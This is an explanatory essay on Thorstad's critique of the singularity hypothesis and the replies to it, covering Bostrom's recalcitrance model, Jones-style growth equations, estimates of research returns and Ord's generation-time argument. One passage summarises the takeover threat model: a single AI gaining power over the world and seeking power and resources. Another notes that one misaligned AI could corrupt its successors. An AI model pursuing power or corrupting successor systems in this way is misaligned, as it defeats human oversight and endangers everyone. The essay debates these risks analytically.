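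Thorstad anticipated complaints about his measures and invited opponents to supply one that rises exponentially. Ord mentions a candidate, the time horizon used by the testing organisation METR. It is roughly how long humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But Ord warns that the measure could go to infinity without AI matching human intelligence. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

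A suitable exponential curve is not hard to find. But Thorstad also asks anyone who says that computers have become millions of times more intelligent to explain why intelligence of that kind brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI. This is harder, because it requires showing how the two abilities are related, which no choice of scale can do.

### The comparison with Turing

That relation is the proportionality thesis. Thorstad finds almost no support for it in Chalmers's article beyond the comparison between Alan Turing and an average person, and he makes two objections to that example.

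One objection is that it samples only the early days of computing, a favourable moment when the easy ideas were still available and nobody had yet run short of resources.

Thorstad also objects that the Turing example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design a computer. Chalmers could reply by restating the argument in terms of design ability alone, as his more general version allows. Thorstad answers that the example then fails because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. Turing's achievements suggest that it was large.

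Both objections succeed. They leave the proportionality thesis without evidence, which is different from showing that it is false.

### Bostrom's model

Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed defence in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Intelligence rises quickly if optimisation power is high or recalcitrance is low.

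In his best-known example, Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant human effort, c, doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Capacity I then grows as I′ = cI, where I′ is its rate of change, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. In other words, each further unit becomes easier to add as the system improves. Eventually the system contributes as much to its own design as the humans do, a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. If we set I = 1 at the crossover, the equation becomes

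I′ = kI(1 + I), with k = ln 2/18 per month.

The 1 in the brackets is the human effort and the I is the system's own. The solution is

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18),

where t is the number of months since the crossover. When I = 2, the left side is 2/3, which gives t = 7.5 months. As I goes to infinity, the left side approaches 1 and t approaches 18. Both figures match Bostrom's. His chapter also has a thousandfold gain within 17.9 months, but the equation gives about 17.97, less than a day before the curve becomes infinite.

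Bostrom presented this as an illustration and expected the model to fail near physical limits, if not sooner. He defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, and a moderate takeoff as one lasting months or years. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one lasting decades, though he did not rule out a slow one. Thorstad slightly overstates this view when he says Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely.

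The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. The table assumes that the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and that its intelligence initially grows at a rate that would double it every 18 months.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Type of growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | hyperbolic | 2.2 years |
| Falls as 1/I^0.8 | hyperbolic | 2.7 years |
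| Stays constant | exponential | 15 years |
| Rises as √I | quadratic | about 130 years |
| Rises as I | linear | about 2,200 years |

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Programmers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, an AI could read the whole Library of Congress, and its owners could buy more hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible but sees no reason why they should lead to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has only taken us so far. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the chapter, one participant asked why an AI that reads quickly would reach human level before reading most of the internet. Language models support this objection, because developers trained them on vast amounts of online text while they were still well below human level. That training largely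 used up this source of sudden improvement on the way to human level.

Bostrom also suggested that programmers might be one insight away from superintelligence, or that an AI's general reasoning might improve unnoticed until it overtook the AI's specialised skills. Thorstad replies that there is no evidence for either possibility, and that both merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

### Moore's law and better algorithms

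Bostrom based his doubling time of 18 months on Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad thinks Bostrom misread the history. Hardware capacity doubled roughly every 18 months, but intelligence did not. The effort was not constant either, since research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model does not produce even exponential growth.

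Thorstad is right about effort, but the point weakens the growth assumptions less than he suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. The eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort needed to add one transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, recalcitrance would have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8, and the table shows that growth would still be hyperbolic.

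Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, as it might on an Elo-like scale, the effort needed to add each unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold. The two philosophers can agree on the history of chips and still disagree about recalcitrance, because they measure intelligence differently.

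Bostrom conceded in an endnote that research inputs had risen, and suggested that better software might make up the difference. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so the computing power needed for a given result halves every 4.6 months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. The hardware slowdown that Thorstad expected therefore need not bring a comparable slowdown in AI.

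Fast progress does not show that research productivity is constant, however, because research effort may be rising too. Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold every year while developers triple their research effort each year. The rate of progress is steady, but each unit of effort contributes only a third as much to it as a year earlier. Refuting Thorstad's claim that ideas are getting harder to find would require showing that a fixed amount of effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement. Effort here includes experiments as well as researchers. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of it could still limit progress even when most of the gains come from algorithms.

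### What Thorstad concludes about risk

Thorstad shows that the two philosophical defences he examined are thin. Chalmers offered little evidence for his crucial assumption, and Bostrom described ways in which growth could be fast without showing that it would be. The weakness of these defences does not show that the hypothesis is false, although Thorstad writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". In a 2022 draft, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended very low confidence in the hypothesis. In the published version, he calls them "undersupported" and recommends low confidence, which fits his arguments better. He also does not examine Yudkowsky's argument about growth in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats the return on reinvesting cognitive work in better minds as the main issue.

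Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a rapid intelligence explosion would give one AI system power over the whole world. Such a system might have almost any goals, and most goals would give it reasons to seek power and resources. Unless people took precautions, the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad attacks the first step, the intelligence explosion. He welcomes newer arguments that don't depend on one, but says they face three additional difficulties. If AI improves more slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, so it is harder to see how one system would dominate. If AI is less powerful, its ability to hack, manipulate people or misuse weapons may fall well short of what an existential catastrophe requires. And if the danger is further off, today's safety research may not apply to the systems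 that eventually cause it, and later generations may be better placed to act.

The last difficulty is the weakest, because slow growth beyond the human level does not mean that human-level AI is far away. The first difficulty also depends on what counts as slow. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, the world would get a decade of progress every year. That is consistent with everything Thorstad says about bottlenecks, and it would leave governments little time to respond.

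In the October 2025 interview, Thorstad said the hypothesis had influenced how philanthropists spend their money. He said the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with each donation, had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from causes such as global health to AI safety. He thought the hypothesis also survived under other names. Some people argue that existential risk is very high this century but will fall enormously if humanity gets through it. When Thorstad asks them why it would fall, the most common answer is that superintelligent AI will protect us, which he thinks relies on the singularity hypothesis.

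Thorstad would not predict where AI was heading. He told Into AI Safety that people who really knew would be trading on Wall Street and keeping it to themselves. He also criticised his fellow sceptics, saying they had embarrassed themselves by announcing that AI would never do something it then did six months later.

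## Replies to Thorstad and the mathematics of explosive growth

The most direct reply to Thorstad is *Rebooting the singularity* (July 2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. They distinguish a weak from a strong singularity hypothesis and argue that both deserve serious attention. Announcing the paper, Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

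### The weak and strong hypotheses

Both versions predict rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The strong version depends on growth assumptions of the kind Thorstad disputes, and the weak version requires less. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson consider the weak version much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Similarly, according to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

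The weaker claim that AI will progress rapidly for a time is easier to defend, because most of Thorstad's reasons for doubt concern whether growth can continue. Chalmers's induction fails if shrinking gains make capability level off at seven times its starting point, but a sevenfold rise within a few years would still be rapid progress.

Thorstad told Into AI Safety in October 2025 that the weak hypothesis is "an entirely different claim" and needs a separate discussion. He complained that its defenders, whom he did not name, cite no earlier source for their definition. He is right that evidence for the weak version does not support Chalmers's conclusion about AI++, but the weak version could still be true and dangerous.

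Thorstad also argues that the case for catastrophe is weaker if AI is slower to develop or less powerful, because rivals and governments have time to respond and the AI may lack the necessary abilities. Ord gives several reasons to worry about rapid progress even if it never leads to an explosion. AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, and faster than companies and society can deliberate. Bigger jumps between releases would leave fewer chances to learn from moderately powerful systems, and one misaligned AI could corrupt all its successors. A lead of a few months would also matter more. If research runs ten times faster, a three-month lead is equivalent to thirty months at the old pace.

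These points weaken Thorstad's claim that rivals would have time to respond. They are less effective against his point about power, because fast progress that stops early may never produce a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Whether the weak hypothesis is "nearly as worrying" therefore depends on how far the rapid progress goes.

### How growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find

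Thorstad had discussed diminishing returns with critics in May 2024, in the comments under Harris's summary of his paper. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, objected that growth can be hyperbolic even when returns to innovation diminish strongly. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, because a defender can strengthen the growth assumptions to compensate. Diminishing returns were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five.

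Sevilla answered that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that his paper was about technology rather than the economy, and that a jump to a higher growth rate differs from a growth rate that keeps rising. The distinction is sound, but it does not answer Sevilla's main point, because in hyperbolic growth the rate does keep rising.

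The model behind this dispute comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. In Ord's notation, with k for the constant, it is

A′ = kL^λ A^(1−β).

For AI research, A is the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, A′ is its rate of change, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. With a constant number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially for any positive β.

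Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Their labour is L = CA, where C is the amount of computing power, because doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

A′ = kC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

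Suppose λ = 0.75 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β = 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold rise, take about 62 months, and the curve would become infinite after about 75 months. If β = 1, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and ten take about 295 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for it.

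Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because growth accelerates when either exceeds 1, but in the faster example the exponent is 1.25 and the ratio is 1.5. If research effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort eventually brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, so researchers can estimate the ratio from the history of a field.

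Ord points out that a model like this describes an efficiency or labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because it predicts ever more AI researchers of the same ability. He thinks it may still give a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. In Chalmers's terms, efficiency is the capacity that amplifies itself, and a defender of the singularity hypothesis still has to show that intelligence rises with it.

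### Estimates of the returns to research

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took estimates of λ/β from a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. After Kirk-Giannini shared the paper on an online forum for feedback, a reader checked the figures against the survey. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, given as 0.082 to 2.42, should have been 0.82. He also corrected one estimate from 1.58 to 1.66. The 1.58 figure came from the survey's more complex statistical model, but he had meant to use its simpler "naive" estimates, which he thought less vulnerable to errors in the choice of model.

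For linear programming, a method of finding the best solution under a set of constraints, the paper gave 1.51, while the reader found a median of 1.077 in the survey. The table shows how much the choice between these values matters if λ = 0.75 and the first doubling took 12 months.

| λ/β | Where the value comes from | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | Lower end of the corrected interval | 12% longer | 211 months |
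| 1.077 | Linear programming, the reader's figure | 4% shorter | 102 months |
| 1.51 | Linear programming, the paper's figure | 16% shorter | 62 months |
| 2.42 | Upper end of the interval | 26% shorter | 43 months |

The misprinted 0.082 would have made each doubling take more than 300 times as long as the last, so the correction helps the paper's case. But the corrected interval still extends below 1, where growth slows. The central estimates make accelerating growth plausible, as Kirk-Giannini and Davidson say, and are more evidence than Chalmers or Bostrom offered. The estimates don't establish that growth would accelerate, especially since they describe human researchers working in particular fields of software.

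### Whether copies count as researchers

The same forum reader objected to the assumption that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. The reader wrote that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time or training does not make its answers twice as good, and that OpenAI's results show accuracy rising linearly as computing power rises exponentially.

Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on different tasks in parallel instead of trying to improve one answer. He imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. Her copies would start with the same ideas and training but could learn new skills and develop new ideas. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, so later recruits would tend to be worse. He concluded that the value of copies grows almost in proportion to their number.

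The reader accepted this for a few copies of Ava but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory", with her blind spots in every team. The reader argued that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, and that five copies of ChatGPT do not produce research ideas five times as good.

How much diversity matters depends on the returns to research. Suppose research labour grows as (CA)^γ, where γ = 1 means copies are as good as additional researchers. Growth accelerates only if γ times λ/β is greater than 1. If λ/β is 1.51, γ can be as low as 0.66, so doubling the copies needs to add only 58% to research labour. If λ/β is 1.077, γ must be at least 0.93, and doubling the copies must add 90%. Kirk-Giannini's argument from Ava makes the first requirement plausible but is too rough to establish the second.

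### Whether fixed computing power would be a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If effort depends equally on labour and experiments, so that it grows as the square root of their product, doubling the labour on a fixed supply of computers raises effort by only 41%. The effective exponent λ falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and if β = 0.5, growth slows instead of accelerating. Ten doublings take about 183 months instead of 62.

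More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power some experiments need, which would ease the bottleneck. This helps less if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models, because those experiments use as much computing power as the company can spare. Whether limited computing power would prevent very rapid growth is still under discussion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) on this question in its review of criticisms of the intelligence explosion.

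Assuming fixed computing power is also too pessimistic in one respect, since the supply can grow. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. If the software loop is not enough on its own, the other two could still drive an explosion. They would take longer, particularly chip production, which requires new factories.

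Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model several such loops at once in a broader analysis, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and economic output pays for further research. They find that these two effects together can offset diminishing returns. According to an account in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's current share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector.

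All these calculations assume that AI can do the research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model did the later stages of another model's training by itself. According to the same article, Anthropic said that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But Anthropic said that no AI system had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, which means designing its own successor without human help. The growth model's assumption of full automation therefore did not yet hold, though we can infer little from this about what would happen once it did.

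### Generation time

In the growth equation, every gain in efficiency immediately adds to the research labour. In reality, developers have to build and train a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that this delay determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, a finite date at which the curve goes to infinity.

If A grows continuously according to A′ = A², starting at 1 with time measured in years, it becomes infinite after one year. If it instead increases only once a year, each time by the square of its current value, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after four years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date, because a fixed generation time allows only finitely many rounds before any given date and each round adds a finite amount.

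Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain from it. Ord's theorem says that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If generation times shrink fast enough, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and if the gains are large enough, those rounds take A past every level. Larger gains cannot compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the rounds last 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, their length approaches zero but the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every round multiplies A by 2^A.

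If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, at about a hundred years, and gains as small as 1/n in the nth round are enough for an asymptote. An asymptote can therefore be a long way off, and growth need not be fast in the meantime.

In the speed explosion, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on. If no generation can take less than three months, the first four doublings are unchanged, and speed reaches 16 times its starting level after 45 months. After that, it doubles every three months. At four years, when the original curve becomes infinite, speed is 32 times its starting level. At five years it is 512 times, and at six years 8,192 times. The curve no longer has an asymptote, but speed still grows sixteenfold a year.

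Each generation in this example brings exactly one doubling. If later generations brought larger gains, growth could keep accelerating despite the three-month floor, but it still wouldn't reach infinity on any date. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate keeps rising, but the curve has no vertical asymptote.

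Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Improving the software that lets a model use tools can take seconds, but improving initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quickest cycles of improvement affect only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too.

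His result favours a steepening curve over a jump to infinity, but it does little to rule out an enormous rise in a short time. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the doubling time falls from 12 months to about two and a half by the tenth doubling. If each doubling took one generation and no generation could take less than three months, the ten doublings, a thousandfold rise, would take only about half a month longer. The singularity hypothesis would then be false under Thorstad's strictest definition, which requires growth towards an asymptote, but most of what worries Kirk-Giannini and Davidson would remain.

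### Where growth would stop

Ord expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling. The middle phases could look like a jump to people used to the first.

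That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack some knowledge, particularly what people do not put into words. The first AI in the sequence might also have flaws that stop the process even earlier, so explosions that start from different systems might end at different levels. None of these ceilings has to be close to the human level, but a defender of Chalmers's conclusion has to argue that the first one AI reaches is far above it.

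In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion. His paper also suggests that even unlimited efficiency might not be enough, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On other tasks, performance might level off however much effective computing power a system has, so AI could remain worse than people at some kinds of work even after a completed efficiency explosion.
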